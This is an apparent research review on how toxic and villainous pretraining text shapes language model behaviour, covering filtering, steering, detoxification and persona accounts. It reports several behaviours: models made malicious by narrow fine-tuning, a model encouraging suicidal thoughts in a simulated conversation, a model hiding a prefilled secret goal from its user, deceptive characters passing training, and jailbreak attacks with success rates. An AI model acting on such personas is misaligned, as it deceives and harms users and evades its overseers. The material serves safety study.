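Solving for p gives about 1.6% for GPT-2 and 0.7% for the C4 model. GPT-2's training text had seven times the share of toxic documents, but its rate of toxic writing was only a little over twice as high. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was almost the same for the two models, at 88% and 87%. This is roughly what we would expect from conditional frequencies when the prompt is already toxic. But the models differ in other ways, and this measure leaves little room for differences when scores are near 100%.

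Counts from different studies are hard to compare even when they use the same classifier. The 0.6% for C4 is the share of documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5, but filtering at that threshold removed 24% of the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used. Much of the gap probably comes from pages with obscenities, which only their version included.

### What else a filter removes

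A toxicity filter also removes harmless text, because classifiers often confuse a topic with a stance toward it. In Ngo and colleagues' study, human raters labeled a sample of the pages marked for removal. Only 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% explained a sensitive subject or argued against harmful views, and 83% were harmless pages on other matters. Among the pages marked to be kept, 93% were in this last group. The removed pages included angry political comments, a complaint about flu coverage and the house rules of a newspaper's comment section.

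This makes it harder to say which text caused the change. The harmful 9% might account for all of it, or the models might have become milder because they were trained on fewer angry arguments in general. The second possibility is compatible with the frequency thesis, but the relevant frequency would be that of heated writing, most of which a count of hateful pages would miss.

Filtering toxic text worsens a model's predictions more on some kinds of text than on others. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, the strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most toxic ones. It also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than on sentences about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. Among the ethnic groups in the test, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered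 model already predicted tweets in African-American English worse than other tweets, and filtering widened that gap.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without filtering any pretraining text. They made GPT-2 less toxic by training it further on harmless comments or by steering or screening its output. One steering method raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in the English more typical of white Americans and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. A second method at full strength made perplexity on African-American English nearly 400 times as high as on the white-aligned tweets, up from about three times.

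Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators often misread African-American English as rude, and many abusive comments name the groups they target, so the classifiers learn to treat both the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. A language model that has learned to avoid both will get a lower toxicity score partly because it mentions these groups less.

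Mendu and colleagues used their labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier that separates pages promoting harm from pages that only discuss it. A developer could use it to remove only the pages promoting harm. If the model's toxic writing then fell as much as it did for Longpre and colleagues, removing the discussion pages would be unlikely to explain the drop they found.

### Recognizing toxic text without writing it

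Longpre and colleagues tested recognition only after training the models on thousands of labeled examples. Every model had the same training on these examples, so the differences must come from pretraining, but the examples may have taught the models some of what they missed because of filtering. Filtering could do more harm to recognition when a model has only a plain instruction to spot abuse. Longpre and colleagues expect results in that setting to correlate strongly with theirs, but they didn't test it.

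Other studies train a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. Welbl and colleagues found that such a classifier did somewhat worse on their most heavily filtered model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its toxic labels that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used the same approach to find out which part of a toxic document teaches which ability. They took OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its text for toxicity, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. About 5% of those tokens now came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They compared several ways of training on them:

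- With ordinary training on everything, the model recognized toxic comments better than the original, but it also wrote far more toxic text.
- With only the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, recognition didn't improve, so practice with Reddit's style wasn't what had helped.
- With the toxic sentences visible to the model but left out of the loss, the model learned to predict what people wrote *after* an insult without learning to predict the insult itself. It recognized toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and wrote little more of it than the original did.

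The last version's training data contained the same kind and amount of toxic text as the ordinary version's, so frequency alone would predict equal propensities, but the two differed greatly. This is strong evidence against premise 2 of the frequency thesis as a general rule, because whether toxic text makes a model toxic depends on what the model is trained to do with it. Developers nearly always use the ordinary loss, which trains the model both to write toxic text and to recognize it. Toxic pages in the training data are therefore a reason to expect somewhat more toxic writing from the base model and equally a reason to expect better moderation, but they aren't evidence of a bad disposition on their own.

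The link between training on a kind of text and recognizing it may hold only for subjects like toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The models lost most of their medical knowledge but could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as before. After some training to refuse medical questions, the version trained with medical words blanked out refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions.

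Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. Consistent with this, their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, where the vocabulary of both was unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words arranged in a hostile way, so a model trained without it has seen the words but not the arrangement. A filter that removes dangerous knowledge and leaves recognition intact therefore doesn't show that a toxicity filter would also leave it intact.

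### Newer and larger models

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Longpre and colleagues trained each of theirs on about 185 billion tokens, judging by the training settings they list, which is roughly a thirtieth of what the developers of Olmo 3 used. Some newer studies test larger models, but they don't measure rude language. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text had a greater effect on larger models, and they cite work in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered weapons-related text from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Neither result shows whether a large model needs to be trained on abusive text to recognize it.

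In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on text that had passed a safety check. The others were also trained on harmful pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and on examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. These additions began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Of the base models, the one trained only on the filtered text was the most likely to continue a harmful text when given its beginning.

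The study shows that removing a subject can protect a model less than adding text that argues against it. Hu and colleagues' documents about a Claude that never hacks its rewards had a similar effect to the added text. None of the models read the harmful pages in their original form, so the study doesn't show that filtering is worse than leaving them in, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results.

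Later training may undo some of the effect of filtering, judging by evidence from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models produced more unsafe images when more of their training images were unsafe, which again fits the frequency thesis in direction. But even models trained without any unsafe images produced some, and fine-tuning on a set of attractive, safe pictures raised the unsafe rate in every model. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had made the models better at producing realistic images of all kinds.

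Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text when pretraining it, even if that makes the base model ruder, and to deal with toxic writing later. They pointed out that developers could already reduce toxic writing after pretraining, with methods such as training on instructions or steering the output, but that a model that has read little abuse starts at a disadvantage in recognizing it.

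## How exposure to toxic text changes later detoxification

Longpre and colleagues' advice to deal with toxic writing after pretraining only makes sense if later training can make a more toxic base model as harmless as a less toxic one. Premise 4 of the frequency thesis implies that it can't, at least not fully, because the effect of toxic text persists through post-training. One way to test the premise is to apply the same detoxification to base models trained on different amounts of toxic text. If the premise holds, the model that was most toxic before detoxification should still be the most toxic afterward.

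Li, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and found that the order can reverse. They attribute the reversal to how a model stores the concept of toxicity.

### Toxicity as a direction

As a model processes text, it turns each token into lists of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. A model has a linear representation of a concept if moving in one fixed direction in that space corresponds to more of that concept. If toxicity is represented this way, researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to labeled examples and use it to estimate how toxic a passage is from how far its activations lie along the toxicity direction.

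A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, models cope by using directions that overlap. This causes trouble for anyone who wants to change one concept and leave the rest alone. Let v be the toxicity direction and w the direction of some other concept, both of length 1. Moving the activations a by a distance s away from toxicity gives a − sv, and the reading for the other concept becomes

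(a − sv) · w = a · w − s(v · w).

If v and w are at right angles, v · w is zero and the other concept's reading doesn't change. If v · w is 0.8, that reading falls by 80% of the distance moved.

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|.

Entanglement runs from 0 to 1. The formula uses the absolute value because concepts that point in opposite directions are as hard to change separately as concepts that point in the same direction. Three directions in a plane, spread as evenly as possible, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them nearly coincide, the third can be almost perpendicular to both, with an entanglement near 0. A model can therefore lower one concept's entanglement by moving the directions of other concepts closer together.

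To test whether common concepts get more room in a network's activations, the researchers trained a toy network with four-dimensional activations on text from three random processes, each with its own rule for which of four symbols follows which. They counted 12 features in this text, four for each process. Any arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions leaves at least one of them with an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The researchers varied one process's share of the text and trained ten networks on each mix. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8.

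By analogy, if a model is trained on text filtered for toxicity, its representation of toxicity may overlap with its representations of unrelated concepts, which would make it hard to suppress toxicity without damaging them too.

### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed selection of about 20 billion tokens from C4. They added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice. Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, versions with more 4chan text trained on more text in total.

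The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%, and they became steadily better at recognizing toxic text. Their general knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, after the same number of training tokens.

The researchers then looked for toxicity in the activations by fitting a probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, using 8,960 Toxigen texts with human toxicity ratings. The probes were more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which may matter more because steering uses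 only the best heads. These results support the explanation less strongly than the toy experiment might suggest, because the researchers measured probe accuracy in the real models, not entanglement itself.

### Steering a model away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its trained weights alone. The version in this experiment, inference-time intervention, works as follows:

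1. Run the model on texts that people have labeled as toxic or harmless, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head on most of these texts, check its accuracy on the rest, and choose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each chosen head, find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text.
4. As the model writes, shift the outputs of these heads along their directions, toward the harmless side.

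The researchers used weak, medium and strong shifts. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased output, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and preference optimization on a general set of ranked answers. They tested each model on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API scored the outputs from 0 to 100. To check for side effects, they measured the loss on ordinary web text.

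| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
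| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 on Toxigen against 41.4. After every treatment, it was less toxic. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3 and the clean model's only to 36.3. With preference optimization instead, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9.

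The base models started eight points apart on Toxigen. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the more toxic model's score by about 12 points and the other's by only two, leaving them less than two points apart. With two training runs per mix, that remaining difference could easily be chance. The result still counts against premise 4, because fine-tuning removed the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had added.

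The benefit stops growing at around 10% 4chan text. Under steering, toxicity was lowest in the 10% model and rose again with more 4chan text, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Toxigen scores after preference optimization followed a similar curve: 33.9 with 5% 4chan, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues tell developers to find the right share by experiment and don't offer 10% as a general rule.

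### How much of the reversal is real

Strong steering produces the most striking scores, but it also damages the model. It raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which increased its perplexity on ordinary text by 84%, compared with 32% for the clean model. If the 10% model really represented toxicity more separately from other features, we would expect steering of the same strength to damage it less than the clean model, but at medium and strong settings it damaged it more.

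Comparing models at similar loss is fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. On Toxigen, the 10% model is still clearly less toxic. It scores 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only gets down to 19.8 even at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage disappears under heavier steering, where the 10% model scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88. The researchers also picked the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity under steering, which slightly biases the comparison in its favor.

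Preference optimization provides better evidence than steering because the losses are nearly equal and the gap is large on both tests. Developers of real assistants also widely use preference optimization but may not use steering at all.

A test against adversarial prompts was less conclusive. The researchers used an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against either model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a gap of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

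The models in this study were trained on about a three-hundredth as much text as Olmo 3 was in pretraining, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. 4chan is also an extreme source. Its posts are concentrated abuse in a distinctive style, while most toxic text on the web appears among ordinary pages. The study had no comparison model trained with an extra 10% of harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit could come from exposure to informal argument. Wang and colleagues' experiment makes this less likely, since the harmless sentences from their Reddit documents didn't improve recognition. The study scored the output only with Perspective, which measures toxicity but not whether the text makes sense, so a heavily steered model that writes garbled text could get an excellent score.

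### Frequency and linear representations

Research on factual knowledge supports the idea that frequent concepts get cleaner directions. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They found a correlation of 0.82 between how often the two names appear together in the pretraining text and how well a linear formula could take the model's activations from one to the other. Linear representations tended to form once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average, or about 4,000 times for OLMo 1B, the model that Li and colleagues used.

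Such a threshold can't explain the 4chan result by itself. If 0.6% of C4's documents are toxic, as Welbl and colleagues report, and a document averages 500 tokens, then 20 billion tokens of C4 already contain about 240,000 toxic documents. Toxicity is also much vaguer than a fact about a capital city, and it has no fixed pair of words to count. Merullo and colleagues left relations other than facts for later work.

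The theoretical paper *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* offers a possible reason why extra toxic text might still help. In the simplest case it analyzes, how well a model preserves a feature's direction depends on the feature's frequency multiplied by its usefulness for predicting the next token. Tracking hostility probably helps a model predict text on 4chan much more than text on a gardening page. But in general, the theory applies to groups of directions rather than single named features, so it doesn't directly predict what will happen to toxicity.

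A clear internal direction for toxicity also doesn't make a model behave well on its own. In experiments by Sam and colleagues, a linear probe separated safe from harmful text best in the models trained on rewritten harmful pages, refusals and warning markers from the start of pretraining. These weren't the safest base models under ordinary sampling, but they were when the researchers used the warning markers to screen the output. This fits the 4chan result, where the model with the better probes produced more toxic text until someone prompted, steered or trained it further.

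### Labeling toxic text

Developers can also keep toxic text and tell the model which passages are toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored above 0.5. In one version, they began most of these samples with a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" and most of the least toxic samples with the opposite label. In another, the label was a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1". For comparison, they also trained models on text in which harmless samples replaced all the toxic ones.

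They then measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic. Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced this chance by an average of 17%, the numerical labels by 54% and the sentences by 61%. At 8.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced it by about 20% and the sentences by about 70%.

These gains depended on putting the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. Without it, the reductions in toxicity shrank by 43 percentage points for the number labels and 54 points for the sentence labels, to about 11% and 7%, which is less than filtering achieved. We would expect this from conditional frequencies, because toxic text is as common as before but almost never follows a non-toxic label. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in front of a prompt would increase toxicity.

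Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label on their own small model. Toxigen scores fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with the number labels and to 19.0 with the sentence labels, but Real Toxicity Prompts scores fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, according to the toxicity classifier Detoxify. When prompted with only the "good" marker, the models wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Filtering was the next best method overall.

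Models that had ordinary pretraining for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens, and labels only for the rest, remained more toxic than the model trained with labels throughout. The researchers take this as evidence that it is better never to learn a behavior unconditionally than to learn it and then try to unlearn it. On that point the results favor premise 4, since the effect of unlabeled toxic text persisted through a good deal of corrective training. All of the models were still vulnerable to determined users. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that drew offensive replies, toxicity kept rising in every model.

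### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. They had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. For example, a caption on a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then essays on why such requests are wrong.

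All the models then had the same training as assistants, including practice in refusing harmful requests. At that point they looked equally safe, complying with almost none of the harmful requests in standard tests. Then the researchers trained them further on grade-school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety, and the differences appeared:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
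|---|---|
| All pages in their original form | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and screening | about 8% |

For the last row, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text. When the finished model wrote, the software generated several continuations at once and dropped the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Adding the markers only in post-training was much less effective, at about 30%.

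These results support part of premise 4. The effects of pretraining text outlasted post-training, even though tests right after post-training couldn't detect them. But the model trained on only the safest pages did worst, the opposite of what we would expect from counting harmful pages. Maini and colleagues think it had never learned what unsafe text looks like, and Tice and colleagues see a similar pattern with text about AI systems. But the gap between 38.8% and 43.8% is modest, and the safest pages also cover fewer subjects. The larger improvements further down the table came from text the researchers added, so they don't show that the original harmful pages are good for a model. The tests also measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different behavior from writing insults.

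Adding more corrective text doesn't reliably make a model safer. Sam and colleagues used the same kinds of text and found that, with ordinary sampling, models were safest after training on mathematics if the corrective text was introduced a fifth of the way through pretraining. Models that received it from the start got more of it but were slightly less safe.

Two other projects from 2026 support rewriting harmful text rather than deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote hateful posts while keeping as much of their meaning as possible. They trained a small model on the hateful posts, then steered a larger model away from words that the small model rated as likely, so the cleanup relied on a model with heavy exposure to hate. After fine-tuning on the rewritten posts, GPT-2 XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42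 to 0.18. The experiment involved no pretraining from scratch, and the Detoxify classifier both helped choose the rewrites and scored the final output.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models whose pretraining text included short reflections on whether the preceding passage was safe. These models classified unsafe text better than models with safety training only at the end, and with suitable post-training they were also harder to attack. In separate medical tests, the reflections stopped models from producing unsafe behavior that they had generalized from safe text, which filtering and rewriting failed to do.

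Removing text can also make later training easier, as it did when Rathi and Radford blanked out individual medical words. But when they removed whole documents, refusal training worked badly, and the models had trouble distinguishing questions they should refuse from ones they should answer.

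## Characters in training text and the assistant the model plays

Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" markers worked because they indicated what kind of sentence was coming. Ordinary text has no such markers, but most of it has a speaker, and knowing who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict. Since 2022, researchers have developed several related accounts in which a language model learns to predict a great many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. If these accounts are right, a count of villainous text mostly measures how much practice the model has had at predicting villains, rather than how villainous its assistant will be.

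### From authors to an assistant

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models sometimes form a rough, partial representation of a writer's beliefs and goals, which then affects what the models write. Suppose a text claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the evidence. Few authors in the training data believe this, but a model still has to predict what else such an author would believe.

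Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. The first kind believes a set of statements A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% with only the third. After five statements, a linear probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for the first kind of author, the network produced statements from A 89% of the time.

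The mix of authors in the training text predicted the mix of articles the network wrote without a prompt. It would poorly predict how the network continues an article whose author is already clear. Real text is much messier, and Andreas points out that real models often fail to keep an author's beliefs consistent.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a base model prompted to act as an assistant continues a dialogue as that character would. The user's messages also shape the character, so a user can lead the model into a very different part. The model draws its parts from the novels, screenplays, interviews and news stories in its training text. One of them is the rogue AI of science fiction that attacks people to protect itself.

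An actor usually knows the part before the play begins, but a model's character isn't fixed when a conversation starts. Shanahan and colleagues therefore add a second picture, taken from the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), in which the model is a simulator and the characters are things it simulates. At each point in a conversation, many characters are still compatible with what has been said. The researchers compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one at the start.

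On this view, a base model has no true character underneath the ones it plays. When a user gets a chatbot to make threats, the threats show that the model can play a threatening character, not that it has a hidden agenda. That ability isn't surprising given what people write.

Developers want a single character, though, and have to specify it. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant started out badly underspecified, and that models fill the gaps partly with what people have written about language models. One commenter noted that many possible characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training. Text about misaligned models might then affect which of these characters the model ends up with, without changing how it behaves during training. Another commenter agreed with most of the essay but doubted that discussing future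 alignment problems has a substantial effect.

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them into the assistant. Each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, so to predict the example's effect, we ask what sort of character would respond that way and expect the assistant to become more like it. While Shanahan and colleagues were mostly describing base models, which have no fixed character, Marks and colleagues think that a trained assistant has fairly stable traits and that we can use them to predict what it will do in new situations.

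### A sum over characters

All of these accounts can use the same formula:

P(behavior | prompt) = sum over characters c of P(c | prompt) × P(behavior | c).

The first factor is the character's weight, meaning how probable it is that this character is the one speaking. The second is how often the character behaves in the way we are measuring. Suppose there are only two characters. A helpful one has a weight of 95% and misbehaves 1% of the time, while a villain has a weight of 5% and misbehaves 80% of the time. The assistant's rate of misbehavior is

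0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0495,

or about 5%, and the villain accounts for four-fifths of it.

Adding a million pages of novels about villains to the training text would leave the rate at about 5%, provided the villain's weight in a conversation with an assistant stayed at 5% and villains behaved as they did before. The extra pages are like the 20,000 extra quarrels in the insult example, which changed neither conditional frequency. Stories in which the villain is an AI assistant might have a different effect, because they could raise the villain's weight in conversations with an assistant.

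A single training example can do far more than those million pages. Suppose that post-training includes a reply that the villain would give with a probability of 50% and the helpful character with a probability of 1%. By Bayes' rule, the villain's new weight is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72,

and the rate of misbehavior rises to 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.01, or about 58%. The reply need not show the behavior we are measuring. It could be a piece of sabotaged code, and the behavior could be threatening users, which is how the account explains emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many others. If the user had asked for sabotaged code, the helpful character would have written it too and the weights would hardly have moved, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

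The starting weights also matter. If the villain begins at 0.1% instead of 5%, the rate is 1.1% before the example and only 4.8% after it. Two models with fairly similar rates in tests (1.1% and 5%) can therefore have very different rates after the same further training. Maini and colleagues saw something like this in models with different pretraining text, which seemed equally safe until the researchers trained them on mathematics. So pretraining text could affect propensity even where post-training seems to have erased its influence.

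All of this is an idealization. Real training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps over many examples rather than applying Bayes' rule to a list of characters, and it can change how the helpful character behaves as well as how much weight it has. Characters also blend into one another, and nobody can read their weights off a model. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, and consider it somewhat too strong. The 58% is therefore not a forecast, but the formula is useful for showing which quantities a count of text leaves out.

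### Looking for characters inside models

If models represent characters internally, researchers should be able to find these representations, and changing them should change the assistant. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After they fine-tuned the model on insecure code, or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer the model by shifting its activations along that direction.

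The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehavior most strongly without making the answers incoherent. They named the strongest one "toxic persona". In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training, especially when they told the chatbot to adopt a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior.

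Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire. A satirist who recommends terrible ideas is also a character who gives bad advice, but a count of text about villains would miss satire. Steering with different features led to different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

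The toxic persona feature also became more active after fine-tuning on data with only 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. A villain's weight in the formula may therefore rise noticeably before anyone sees the villain in the output.

As Marks and colleagues describe it, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual traits instead of whole characters. They found directions in a model's activations, called "persona vectors", for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activations along one of these vectors caused the matching behavior. Training data, instructions in the prompt and examples in the conversation could all shift a model along the same vectors, which supports the idea that training and prompting both change which character is speaking. The vector for evil also broke down into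 narrower features, such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text that illustrated them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the assistant among other characters. They had three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, under five different instructions. For every role that a model played well enough, they averaged its activations over the responses, separating those in which it fully became the character from those in which it still called itself an AI. Each of these roles therefore gave one or two averages, and they looked for the directions in which the averages varied most.

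The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ranged from roles such as ghost, bard and leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end of this direction, but in the middle range on the next nine. Lu and colleagues then defined an "assistant axis" as the difference between the average activations of the default assistant and those of the other roles. When they steered models away from the assistant, the models took on other identities more readily, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

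Conversations could move a model along the axis without any steering. Coding and other practical tasks kept it near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own nature moved it away. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts. It did this less when the researchers kept its activations within the normal range. A character's weight can change during a conversation, so a propensity measured on opening messages may underestimate the propensity in long conversations.

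Lu and colleagues also checked whether post-training had created these directions. They repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using responses that the chat version had written, and got nearly identical results. This suggests that the differences between characters come from pretraining. But the comparison covers only one model, and we would expect some resemblance anyway because both versions processed the same in-character text. The directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary assistant replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the replies.

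Occasionally, a character's source is obvious from the output. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", decided not to mention this goal, and gave the user a harmless answer. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have rewarded this goal.

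The completion is good evidence of where the model's idea of a secretive AI comes from. It is weak evidence about Claude's propensity to have secret goals, because the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, and paperclips are a likely continuation of that premise.

### Whether text about villains makes a villainous assistant

None of this shows that more villain text leads to worse behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, came closer to testing that. They repeated the search for features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and chose 126 features with suspicious descriptions. Of these, 25 made a model misaligned when used for steering, while features picked at random from the same pools almost never did. The strongest of the 25, which they called "Harmful Jailbreak Persona",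 made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The researchers then ranked a million web pages from the Olmo 3 pretraining mix by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The high-ranking pages included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, political blogs, and opinion pieces. For features related to sarcasm, the top pages had little in common except a mocking tone.

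For one feature in each of three models, they turned the best-matching pages into training examples. In one version, a language model wrote a question that each page might answer and removed web clutter, but otherwise kept the human author's text as the assistant's reply. In the other, the page served only as inspiration, and a language model wrote both the question and the reply. As a control, they generated examples from random pages in the same way. The results for the two Gemma models, at the same training settings, were:

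| Training examples | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text from matching pages | 2.3% | 73% | 4.6% | 32% |
| Machine-written, from matching pages | 6.3% | 16% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Machine-written, from random pages | 3.8% | – | 4.0% | – |

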